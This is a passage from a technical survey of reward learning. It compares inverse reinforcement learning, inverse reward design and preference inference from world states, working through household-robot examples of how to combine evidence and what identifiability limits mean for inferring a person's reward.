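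Fifty of the questions are about what has already happened. GPT-6 Astra got 56% of these right at its highest effort setting and 64% at a lower one, a difference of only four questions. On questions about what people in a scene think or want, it got 45% at the highest setting. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reproduces a question about the past that resembles the cookie-crumb task. Given a painted landscape, the model must say which side of the frame a traveller with two dogs entered from. The path leads back to the bottom edge. GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models had three tries each and chose the lower left every time, which is close but earns no credit.

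Much of the difficulty seems to lie in seeing the evidence. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of failures to misreading what the image shows, 41% to missing or misreading what it implies, and only 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. When they let models work through an image in many steps, cropping and zooming as needed, the average score on questions about the past rose from about 35% to 55%. Generating images of what might have happened may also help. *AbductiveMLLM* (2026) combines such images with verbal explanations, and it outperformed earlier methods on standard tests of explaining incomplete scenes.

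None of these tests has a model infer a reward and act on it, which would also require it to recognise when the evidence is inconclusive. Models sometimes do recognise this. In one example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model that had seen someone take one step in a block-stacking task gave every candidate goal the same probability, because the step fitted them all. But when Guo and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra what had caused a heap of rubble in a picture, it answered that an earthquake had probably toppled the gravestones. The correct answer was that the picture doesn't show the cause. This would be a serious mistake for a robot inferring preferences, because a heap made by an earthquake is no evidence of what anybody wanted, whereas workers who piled up the rubble may want it left where it is.

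## How behaviour, written rewards and states compare as evidence

A household robot would seldom have to rely on only one kind of evidence. Alice might write it a reward, let it watch her cook and then leave it alone in a flat she has arranged over several years. IRD uses the written reward, IRL uses her behaviour, and state inference uses the arrangement of the flat. These methods require different things of Alice and the robot.

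| | IRL | IRD | State inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot observes | Alice's states and actions along a path | The reward she wrote | One state she left behind |
| What the method assumes she chose among | The paths she could have taken | The rewards she could have written | The paths she could have taken, though the robot sees only where they end |
| What the robot has to know | The features, the dynamics and how reliable she is | The features, the training environment and how she expected the robot to behave there | The features, the dynamics with and without her, where she started and how long she has been acting |
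| What the evidence costs | Her time, or equipment to record her | Her time to write and test a reward | None of her time, but a good model of the past |
| Where it is most informative | Tasks she can do herself | Trade-offs that the training environment forces, even in tasks she can't do herself | Fragile things in her way, and results that take effort |

In the simplest case, all three methods give the same answer. Suppose again that going round the vase lowers Alice's reward by 1, and that breaking it lowers her reward by either 4 or 0. The odds that she cares about the vase rise by a factor of 3.5 if the robot sees her take the detour, or if it only finds the vase intact afterwards. They rise by the same factor if she writes a proxy reward that sends the robot round a vase in training, provided that half of the proxies she could have written send it round the vase and half send it through.

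Behaviour and the final state give different answers when some information is hidden from the robot. If it doesn't know which side of the room Alice started from, an intact vase raises the odds that she cares about it by a factor of only 1.5. A robot that had watched her would know whether the vase was in her way. Since the final state is part of the path, a recording of a walk contains at least as much evidence as its result. State inference can make up for this by drawing on a longer period, because the vase may have survived thousands of walks that nobody recorded.

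### Options, behaviour and choice

Jeon and colleagues describe all of this evidence with a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, a map $\psi$ from each option to the behaviour it stands for, and a Boltzmann choice:

$$P(c^* \mid w, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c^*)}[w \cdot f(\tau)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[w \cdot f(\tau)]\big)}.$$

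The map is necessary because a reward function gives values to paths, not to sentences, buttons or lists of weights.

- **Demonstration.** The options are the paths Alice could show the robot, and each path maps to itself.
- **Proxy reward.** The options are the proxies she could write, and each maps to the paths the robot would take with it in the training environment. This gives IRD's observation model.
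- **World state.** The options are the states the world could be in, and each maps to the past paths that end there, all with equal probability.

The same method covers evidence that nobody had thought of as a choice. Alice can press a robot's off switch or do nothing. The method maps pressing the switch to the robot's path so far, followed by standing still. If she presses it as the robot heads for the vase, the robot can infer that she prefers it to stand still rather than do whatever it was about to do.

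Demonstrations fit the recipe well as long as the world is not random. When chance affects outcomes, treating complete paths as options wrongly assumes that a person can choose to have good luck, a fault Gleave and Toyer found in the older maximum entropy model. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by mapping choices to single actions and valuing each action by its expected reward.

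World states are harder to treat as choices. A state is what remains after Alice does her chores, not an option she picked to tell the robot something. Jeon and colleagues say that she "leaks" this information. This evidence doesn't depend on what she believes about the robot, whereas a proxy reward can mislead the robot if she is wrong about how it plans. But she has made no effort to be clear, so the robot can't assume that she would have made an important preference visible.

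RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a state, while the formula above averages the paths' rewards and then takes the exponential. Suppose there are three ways across the room: a direct one that breaks the vase, a detour that lowers the reward by 1 and a very long detour that lowers it by 5. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of an intact vase is as follows.

| Method | Alice does not mind | Breaking it costs her 4 | Ratio |
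|---|---|---|---|
| RLSP adds the probabilities of the two detours | 0.27 | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| The common form averages their rewards | 0.05 | 0.73 | 15 |

The long detour lowers the average as much as if half of all careful people took it, though hardly anyone would. This makes avoiding the vase look harder than it is, so the robot becomes too sure that Alice cares about it.

A more basic problem is that the common form gives every state the same probability if Alice has no preferences, so she is as likely to leave a house of cards as any particular heap. RLSP gives the house of cards a tiny probability, because almost no sequence of careless actions builds one. A house of cards is evidence of Alice's preferences because it is so unlikely without them, so RLSP's sum is the better model, even though it fits the common form less neatly.

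### Evidence that hides part of the path

RLSP does fit another general scheme exactly. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, consider an observer who sees only a summary $\sigma$ of each path. The likelihood adds up the paths that could have produced it:

$$P(\sigma \mid w) = \sum_{\tau} P(\sigma \mid \tau)\, P(\tau \mid w).$$

If the summary is the whole path, this is ordinary IRL. If the summary is only the last state, this is the problem RLSP solves, as Shah and colleagues point out. The cookie-crumb model also has this form, with the crumbs as the summary.

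Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's example lies between the extremes. Alice can commute by several routes with different scenery, and the observer knows only how long her journey took. Suppose the route through an industrial estate takes 20 minutes, and the routes along the river and through the forest both take 30. A 30-minute journey suggests that she will give up ten minutes for better scenery, but it doesn't show whether she prefers water or trees. The observer also has to know what the summary measures, because the inference would fail if the 30 minutes included a stop for coffee.

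They tested a version of this on grids with two or three kinds of terrain, using only each trip's starting cell and number of steps. Adding up every possible path soon became too slow, but simulating a sample of paths recovered the weights about as accurately. In one example, the ratio between two weights was clear but their overall size was uncertain, and a single best estimate would have hidden that uncertainty.

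They also applied the method to real people searching for items in a computer menu, using only the time each search took. The fitted model predicted average times of 980 milliseconds when the item was present and 430 when it was absent, close to the true 970 and 470. It was much less accurate about behaviour that the search times left out, predicting 3.1 eye movements per search when the item was present, while people made 2.2. A model can therefore reproduce a summary well and still be wrong about the behaviour it summarises, which is a risk for RLSP too.

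### Multiplying the evidence

If several pieces of evidence are independent given the true reward, the robot can multiply their likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues did with proxies for different environments. It can also combine different kinds of evidence, each with its own $\beta$, since Alice may be better at walking round vases than at choosing weights. If she takes a detour and separately writes a proxy that avoids the vase, the combined evidence is as strong as two separate detours, and the robot's belief that she cares rises to 93%.

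Evidence about the same event is not independent. If the robot watches Alice walk round the vase and then sees that the vase is intact, the second observation adds nothing, because her path already implied it. A robot that multiplied the evidence from both observations as if they were independent would reach 93% instead of the correct 78%.

The product also leaves out people's choice of which kind of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues observe that this choice is itself evidence when several kinds are available. If Alice switches the robot off when she could have nudged its arm, she probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

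Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot arm to show the benefit of combining evidence. The arm must trade off efficiency against its distance from a table and a person, and they start with 1,371 candidate sets of weights for these goals. A proxy reward that works in two training environments rules out many candidates, but some of the rest still produce bad paths in two test environments. One improved path and one comparison then rule out enough candidates that all those left give the best path in all four environments. Because the researchers treat every answer as perfectly reliable, the example shows that the sources can complement each other but not how well the combination would work if people made errors.

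### When the sources disagree

If one of the observation models is false, multiplying the two likelihoods can make the robot confident of something that neither source supports, as in the example of the pasta that Alice had neither asked for nor chosen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore give four requirements for combining two rewards when either may be wrong.

First, the combination should keep any behaviour that both rewards lead to. If both have the robot use soap on the dishes, the robot should not have to ask about soap. Second, it should allow for errors in individual weights, so that the true reward could take its weight for cake from one source and its weight for pasta from the other. Third, it should allow compromises. Suppose Alice says that she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest, and the choices are \$1 for nine hours, \$2 for five, \$6 for two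 and \$9 for one. Her statement favours the one-hour flight and her past purchases favour the nine-hour one, but she may well want a flight in between. Finally, the combination should treat the two behaviours about equally, however large the numbers in each reward are.

No method that they compared meets all four.

| Method | Keeps shared behaviour | Allows errors in single weights | Allows compromises | Balances the two behaviours |
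|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards | Only if all behaviour is the same | No | No | No |
| Gaussian around their average | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random weighted averages | Only if all behaviour is the same | No | No | Roughly |
| Take each weight from either reward | Only if every such mix agrees | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random averages of those mixes | Only if every such mix agrees | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
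| Multitask IRD | Yes, for each feature | No | No | Yes |
| Multitask IRD with mixed weights | Only if every such mix agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding two rewards together, as Shah and colleagues did to combine Alice's inferred reward with her instructions, can make a robot damage something it would have left intact under either reward alone. Suppose the robot can fetch cake, fetch toast, or fetch a tray that counts as 0.8 of each but knocks over a vase. One reward gives 1 for cake and the other gives 1 for toast. A robot following either reward alone leaves the vase intact. The sum of the rewards gives 1.6 for the tray and only 1 for cake or toast, so the robot fetches the tray and breaks the vase. Multitask IRD avoids this because it works from the behaviour that each reward produces, and the vase stays intact in both cases.

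The Gaussian method has the opposite fault, because it stays uncertain when the sources agree. In the kitchen test where RLSP gave cake a weight of 0.1 and the written reward gave it 1, the Gaussian method's average weight was 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.71. That leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, and the robot didn't bake any.

Multitask IRD occasionally fails to make dough, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute to its IRL step. When every observed path leads to toast, IRL may give cake and dough negative weights instead of zero. Each sample from the combined distribution also needs a complete run of IRL, which would take a lot of computation outside a toy environment like this kitchen.

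The choice between making dough and keeping the flour for pasta showed that the first two requirements conflict. Which one matters more depends on whether the robot can ask Alice before it does something irreversible.

### Which evidence to collect

A robot that can ask for evidence should start with the kind that narrows down the reward fastest. In gridworld simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain the pattern by treating each answer as a constraint on the weights. With perfectly reliable people, a preference for path $\tau^+$ over $\tau^-$ means that

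$$w \cdot \big(f(\tau^+) - f(\tau^-)\big) \ge 0.$$

A comparison gives one constraint on the reward, while a demonstration gives many, because the path shown has to be at least as good as every alternative. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the fewest rewards still possible. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the fewest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops, because comparisons can rank two bad paths and demonstrations only show what is best. For the same reason, active IRD benefits from comparing inferior proxies.

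Larian and colleagues also show that even unlimited feedback can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Their algorithm therefore picks a set of informative environments, then picks the questions to ask in each. It led to lower regret in new environments than spreading the same number of questions evenly.

People make errors when they give feedback, and these errors affect some kinds of feedback less than others. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds in ten environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. As they added noise, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their resemblance to the true reward, while those learned from descriptions lost less. But resemblance was a poor predictor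 of behaviour. In one task, a simulated humanoid trained on a learned reward that correlated only weakly with the true one performed almost as well as an expert.

Averaging the six learned rewards worked as well as the best single kind of feedback for the running cheetah, but no better than the average kind for a two-legged walker. This is some evidence that adding more kinds of feedback doesn't always help. However, averaging finished rewards is cruder than multiplying likelihoods, as the Bayesian approach does, so this isn't a fair test of that approach.

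Neither study included written rewards or world states. In the common form, a proxy reward should work much like a demonstration, since it implies that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as any other proxy would have produced. The only comparison for states is a small illustration by Jeon and colleagues, in which a robot learns about a rug. Their modified version of state inference narrowed down the reward about as much as a correction or a spoken instruction did.

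### Using IRD to supply a prior for RLSP

IRD and RLSP could also be used in sequence. Rohin Shah suggested running IRD on the reward written for training, then using its posterior as the prior for RLSP once the robot is in the real world.

In the lava example, the robot is 88% sure after IRD that Alice dislikes grass more than dirt, but it still gives even odds to lava weights of 0 and −6. Suppose it now works in a place where a worn track crosses four cells of dirt, although crossing a single cell of lava would have been shorter. If Alice made the track and had only these two routes, the track is as informative as a second proxy written for a map with lava. The robot's belief that lava is harmful again rises to 98%, and it keeps what it learned about grass.

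Shah thought that a robot with such a combined posterior might not need cautious planning, and in this example it doesn't. The expected weight of lava is now −5.9. The shortcut over two cells of dirt and one of lava has an expected reward of −7.9 and the detour has −6, so even a robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour. It would still need caution for any terrain that neither the training environment nor the track provided evidence about.

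The two methods are hard to combine because they assume different settings. IRD, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, needs a training environment separate from the one where the robot is deployed. RLSP assumes a single environment in which a person has been acting for some time. Shah noted that the existing IRD test worlds can't be used to test the combination, because no person has acted in them. A test would need a training world for the designer and a second world that a person with the same preferences had already shaped.

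The two rewards also have to be about the same agent's behaviour. The track is evidence of how much Alice minds crossing lava herself, whereas her proxy is evidence of how she wants the robot to behave. If the robot is fireproof, she might be happy for it to take the shortcut.

### Recording people instead

A robot's makers could record people directly if they want to learn as much as possible. In the same discussion, Shah considered a proposal to attach recording devices to many people for months or years and run IRL on the results. He expected this to work much better than RLSP, even if RLSP could look further into the past, because the recordings would contain far more data. He also thought RLSP was more fragile, since small mistakes about the dynamics, the features or the available actions lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

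He thought maximising RLSP's reward might do less damage because it tends to favour keeping things as they are, even though it captures less of what people care about. But he expected both methods to give bad results if a system simply maximised the reward they inferred.

No experiment has compared the two on that scale. Lindner and Shah's comparison of Deep RLSP with GAIL doesn't settle the question, because GAIL received at most 50 observed transitions. Shah's expectation is still plausible, since watching Alice removes most of the guesswork about where she started and what she did. But Alice and everyone who visits her would have to agree to be recorded, and Kangasrääsiö and Kaski list privacy among the reasons observers often get only summaries.

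## Which rewards the evidence cannot tell apart

Even years of recordings would leave some questions about Alice's reward open. If two rewards would lead her to do exactly the same things, every recording fits both equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the robot ends with the odds it started with, as it did for the lava. Identifiability concerns which rewards the robot could not tell apart even with unlimited evidence.

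*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that ambiguous evidence limits how reliably any procedure can choose the right action. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records but require different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records behaves the same way in both, so its chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most 1. It therefore fails at least half the time in at least one of them. More records of the same kind don't help, but an experiment or a reliable statement from the person can.

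### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell noticed that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour of an optimal agent. The Boltzmann model rules this reward out unless Alice chooses uniformly at random. Under the model, her choices also depend on the size of her reward, but they can't separate it from her reliability, $\beta$, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all her choice probabilities unchanged. If she is perfectly optimal, her behaviour doesn't reveal the size at all.

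Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. It gives each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward of 1 is worth if it comes one step later. When the discounted rewards are summed along an endless path, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The total reward of every path from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best path stays the best.

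Suppose Alice's home has only a hall and a kitchen, and at each step she either stays or goes to the other room. She gets a reward of 1 for each step she begins in the kitchen, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The table shows her true reward and two shaped versions, both with a potential of 0 for the hall.

| Move | True reward | Kitchen potential 10 | Kitchen potential 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
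| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 1 | −9 | −19 |

If Alice starts in the hall, going to the kitchen and staying there is worth 9 under all three rewards. Yet the rewards seem to describe different people. The first person likes being in the kitchen. The second likes arriving there and hates leaving, but gets nothing from being there. The third appears to dislike every minute there. No recording of Alice in this home could show which of these people she is, even if she makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes.

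Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom is left in the Boltzmann case. For any observed policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward explains the policy and gives the states those values:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

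Here $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$. With two rooms and two actions, the reward consists of four numbers. Alice's policy supplies only two, since the probabilities in each room add up to 1. The other two are the values of the rooms. In general, the policy leaves one number per state free.

Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward $\lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. If $\lambda = 1$ and Alice goes from the hall to the kitchen 90% of the time, she gets −0.11 for going and −2.30 for staying. This reward describes someone who never thinks ahead and likes doing what she usually does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey comparing IRL with a field of economics that has studied the same problem for decades, uses this reward to show that a reward can fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong.

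Economists often remove this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. This gives a unique answer, but it may be wrong. For example, assuming that staying put has zero reward in both rooms gives the middle version in the table, with a kitchen potential of 10.

A more natural restriction, used by the methods in earlier sections, is that the reward depends only on the state. Shaping normally makes the reward depend on the action, because different actions lead to states with different potentials. In the two-room home, the only way to avoid this is to give both rooms the same potential, which just adds a constant to the reward. The robot can therefore identify the reward up to a constant if it knows $\beta$ and rightly assumes that only the room matters. That assumption is false if Alice also dislikes walking, because her reward then depends on her action as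 well.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues, for different kinds of evidence, the changes to a reward that no amount of that evidence can reveal.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy, with every optimal action shown | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
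| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of one action |
| Paths sampled from that policy | The same, and any change to situations she can never reach |
| Comparisons of path segments with Boltzmann errors | Only changes to moves that are impossible |
| Comparisons of path segments without errors | At least a change of scale, and in some environments more |

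Comparisons with errors reveal more than perfect ones because Alice's error rate depends on how far apart she values the two options. If she never made mistakes, the robot would learn only her ranking. This advantage depends on her errors having exactly the Boltzmann form. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well and assumes only that her average loss shrinks towards zero. Under this weaker assumption, an observer can in general infer only her preferred action in each state.

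Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes can leave its average reward unchanged. Suppose Alice's oven produces a good cake or a burnt one with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for a good cake and 0 for a burnt one average 2, as do rewards of 2 and 2, or 1,000 and −996. If nothing else she does affects which cake she gets, we can infer only the average from how often she bakes.

Recent work extends these results to more general settings, but the ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows continuous states and actions, and finds that for a fixed start and fixed dynamics, the reward is identifiable only up to shaping and changes to its values in cases that never occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also treats the ambiguity as a property of the model that a better estimator cannot remove.

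### What a second environment adds

Shaped rewards agree only for the discount factor used to construct them. Suppose Alice becomes more patient, with $\gamma = 0.99$, while the numbers in the table stay the same. Under her true reward, she still goes to the kitchen and stays. Under the shaped version with a kitchen potential of 20, staying there for ever is worth −100, so she would accept −19 to leave and then remain in the hall. Watching her at both levels of patience would therefore show which of the two rewards she has.

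Cao and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour under two discount factors, or in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, identifies their reward up to a constant. The condition is that no two sets of state values, one for each environment, could produce the same change in reward for every state and action, unless at least one set is constant. In the two-room home, any two different discount factors satisfy this condition. Two nearly identical environments may technically satisfy it, but small errors in the estimated behaviour will then cause large errors in the inferred reward.

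A deadline can have the same effect as a second discount factor. With one move left, Alice's choice depends on the reward of that move and the value of the final state. With two moves left, it also depends on what she could do next. If she starts in the hall and the robot knows the value of the final state, the robot can recover the reward up to a constant by watching her choose with two moves left and then with one.

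This doesn't work in every environment. If Alice had to switch between the two rooms at every step, adding $c$ to the reward in the hall and subtracting $c/\gamma$ in the kitchen would never affect her behaviour. The robot could not detect the change, however long it watched.

### The condition for written rewards

The likelihood that IRD uses gives a similar condition for proxies. Suppose two candidates for Alice's true weights are $w$ and $w + \delta$. For a proxy $\tilde w$, the ratio of their likelihoods is

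$$\frac{P(\tilde w \mid w + \delta, \tilde M)}{P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M)} = \exp\big(\beta\, \delta \cdot \bar f(\tilde w)\big)\, \frac{\tilde Z(w)}{\tilde Z(w + \delta)}.$$

The ratio of normalising constants is the same whichever proxy she writes. For the two candidates to be indistinguishable, the exponential must therefore also be the same for every proxy, which means that

$$\delta \cdot \bar f(\tilde w) = c \quad \text{for every } \tilde w \text{ she could write}.$$

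Conversely, if $\delta$ gives the same value $c$ to the average features of every behaviour that a proxy could produce, then $\tilde Z(w+\delta) = e^{\beta c} \tilde Z(w)$ and the ratio is exactly 1, so $w$ and $w+\delta$ are indistinguishable.

In the earlier example, one route crosses four cells of dirt and the other crosses two cells of grass, and both reach the target. Their feature counts, in the order dirt, grass, lava and target, are (4, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 1). They differ by (4, −2, 0, 0), so even unlimited proxies for this map would reveal only one number, four times the dirt weight minus twice the grass weight.

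The evidence leaves the weights for lava and the target undetermined. It also cannot distinguish weights of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass from weights of −2 and −5, because the dirt route is better by 2 under both pairs. On a new map with one route over eight cells of dirt and another over three of grass, the dirt route scores higher under the first pair (−8 against −9), but the grass route scores higher under the second (−15 against −16).

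A proxy for another map adds a condition of the same form, possibly with a different constant $c$. Only differences $\delta$ that satisfy all the conditions remain hidden, so new maps help if their routes trade off the features in new proportions. With enough such maps, including some where a bad proxy makes the robot miss the target, the robot can identify all four weights if it knows $\beta$. Otherwise it can learn only the ratios between the weights.

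### The condition for states

For a fixed model of Alice and her surroundings, two rewards that imply the same probabilities for paths also imply the same probabilities for final states. The final state can therefore never reveal more about her reward than the path does. Skalse and colleagues prove the general principle that anything computed from a piece of evidence leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the evidence itself.

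A robot can sometimes distinguish two rewards by watching a person act, but not by seeing only the final state. Suppose Alice walks to her desk either through the garden or along a corridor, and nothing about the final state shows which way she came. With $\beta = 1$, she takes the garden route 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more to her than the corridor, and 5% of the time if it is worth 3 less. A few recorded walks would show which route she prefers. But she ends up at her desk either way, so a robot that only sees her there learns nothing about her preference.

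If nothing in the world is random, the condition can be written like the one for IRD. Let

$$U_w(s) = \ln \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s} \exp\big(w \cdot f(\tau)\big),$$

which combines the value and the number of the ways to reach $s$. The probability of finding $s$ is $\exp(U_w(s))$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all reachable states. Two weight vectors are therefore indistinguishable exactly when their $U$ values differ by the same constant for every reachable state.

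Suppose Alice has only two routes, one that breaks the vase and carries a penalty of $v$, and a detour that leaves it intact and carries a penalty of $d$. $U$ is then $-v$ for the broken vase and $-d$ for the intact one, so we can infer only $v - d$ from the state. Penalties of $v = 4$ and $d = 1$ give the same probability of an intact vase as $v = 10$ and $d = 7$. Observing her path would add no information here, because only one route leads to each final state.

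These conditions describe what the robot could learn from unlimited independent proxies or final states. IRD usually has one proxy and RLSP has one state, so in practice the posterior remains spread over many rewards that the robot could tell apart with enough data.

### Why the best-fitting reward can be useless

Without a short list of features, RLSP could explain any room by inferring that Alice values exactly its observed state. As the reward for that state grows, the probability of finding the room in that state approaches the maximum her actions could achieve, so no other reward can fit the observation better. That maximum is 1 if she has time to reach the state and nothing is random.

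Her true reward usually fits the observed room much worse than a reward for exactly that room does. Suppose she cares about the vase but not about which of two shelves each of her ten books is on. If she shelves them carelessly, so that each book is equally likely to end up on either shelf, all 1,024 arrangements are equally likely. With the earlier probability of 0.95 that the vase is intact, the observed room has a probability of about 0.0009 under her true reward. It is more than 1,000 times as probable under the reward for exactly that room.

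As with the shuffled deck, Alice could have wanted any of the arrangements. A robot that divides its prior among them gives each about a thousandth of it, which roughly cancels the advantage. A method that just looks for the best fit makes no such correction, so it needs features that cannot single out one arrangement of the books.

IRD has a similar problem. If the robot always takes its best route, a very large multiple of Alice's proxy explains her choice of proxy at least as well as any other weights, because the behaviour the proxy produces is the best available under that multiple. Choosing only the most likely reward could therefore bring back the literal reading that IRD is meant to avoid. IRD needs the whole posterior, which shows that other rewards fit just as well or nearly as well.

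### Separating goals from mistakes

All the conditions so far assume that the robot knows how Alice turns her reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the map from reward to behaviour a planner, $p$, so Alice's policy is $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is her reward. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows her complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Their argument has four steps.

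1. The policy fixes only the pair of planner and reward. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into exactly this policy.
2. Some useless pairs are almost as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Every pair produces the policy when the planner acts on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy, and a few useless pairs take hardly any more code.
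3. Reversing both parts of a pair gives the same policy and adds very little code. A person who competently pursues $R$ behaves just like one who wants the opposite and always does the worst she can.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify which parts of human behaviour are mistakes.

Alice's detour around the vase shows what the pairs look like.

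| What she wants | How she plans | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase and a short walk | Well, with occasional mistakes | The reasonable pair |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions | Useless but simple |
| To take exactly the actions she takes | One step ahead | Useless but simple |
| To avoid exactly the actions she takes | One step ahead, choosing the worst | Useless but simple |
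| A broken vase and a long walk | Chooses badly, with occasional lapses into sense | About as simple as the reasonable pair |

Observing a second environment can often remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because these planners all make the same predictions in every environment. If the robot has no other information, then for any policy it adopts, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

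Armstrong and Mindermann support the fourth step with evidence that human judgements of rationality are complicated. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a complete account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgements vary with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. The biases that make the reasonable pair complex also make the behaviour complex. If people's brains contain something like a goal and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might have the same two parts.

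This ambiguity matters more for a robot than for physics, where the same argument might seem to apply. A list of everything that ever happens fits the history of the universe perfectly, yet physicists still find simple laws. They mainly need correct predictions, so two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful to them. A robot that takes the reward from a pair and maximises it needs the right division, which the predictions don't determine.

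Even if the fourth step is wrong, the reversed pair remains a problem. A planner that maximises a reward and one that minimises a cost are about equally long as programs. A short program for Alice's behaviour might contain a number for each state without showing whether she seeks high numbers or avoids them. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. It depends only on the product $\beta r$, so reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $r$ leaves every probability unchanged. IRL, IRD and inference from states all rule out the reversed pair by assuming that $\beta$ is positive.

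### Supplying the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as acting well and behaviour alone can't establish them. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they have made. People must therefore share some of these assumptions, and designers could give them to a robot.

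One way to supply them is to watch people do tasks for which the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from many such examples how behaviour corresponds to rewards. Earlier work instead used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's reliability or their beliefs about the world. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. By assuming this reward and restricting what the players might believe, the researchers could infer how the players thought serve direction affected their chances.

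Another approach is to learn the goals and the mistakes together. Filan (2020) interviewed Rohin Shah about one such attempt. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising system of this kind that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. That starting point is the assumption their argument requires, and it makes the reversed planner an unlikely result because that planner is as far from rational as possible.

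The main objection is that a planner learned in one setting may not apply in another. Suppose Alice plays a game for money, and the robot estimates that $\beta = 3$. At home she is less attentive, so $\beta = 1$, and keeping the vase intact is worth 3 more to her than breaking it. Her choices fit a product of $\beta$ and this difference, $1 \times 3 = 3$. The robot still assumes that $\beta = 3$, so it infers a difference of only 1. It would then break the vase for an extra task reward of 2, although the vase is worth 3 to her. The robot can't detect the error from her behaviour at home, because both explanations fit it equally well.

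*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in people's comparisons of options. Its model treats the log-odds of a choice as attention times the difference in reward, plus a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer. If Alice chooses option A over option B 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. With no default, she may prefer A by 1 and give the choice her full attention, or prefer A by 4 and give it a quarter of her attention. She may even prefer B by 1, if she gives the choice her full attention but has a default of 2 in favour of A. Without restrictions on attention and defaults, a larger model, more comparisons or a prior over rewards can't reliably recover what she would prefer after careful thought.

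Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but this doesn't guarantee that it has correctly inferred values it can't observe. Paul Christiano recommends that research on inferring goals focus on modelling people's mistakes, especially when the aim is to do better than the person being watched. A robot that only had to imitate Alice could copy her mistakes without recognising them.

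So the reply is right that a robot can obtain the assumptions it needs. But people have to supply them, by labelling some rewards or deciding what counts as a mistake, and the robot can't fully check those assumptions by watching more behaviour.

### Mistaken beliefs and missing concepts

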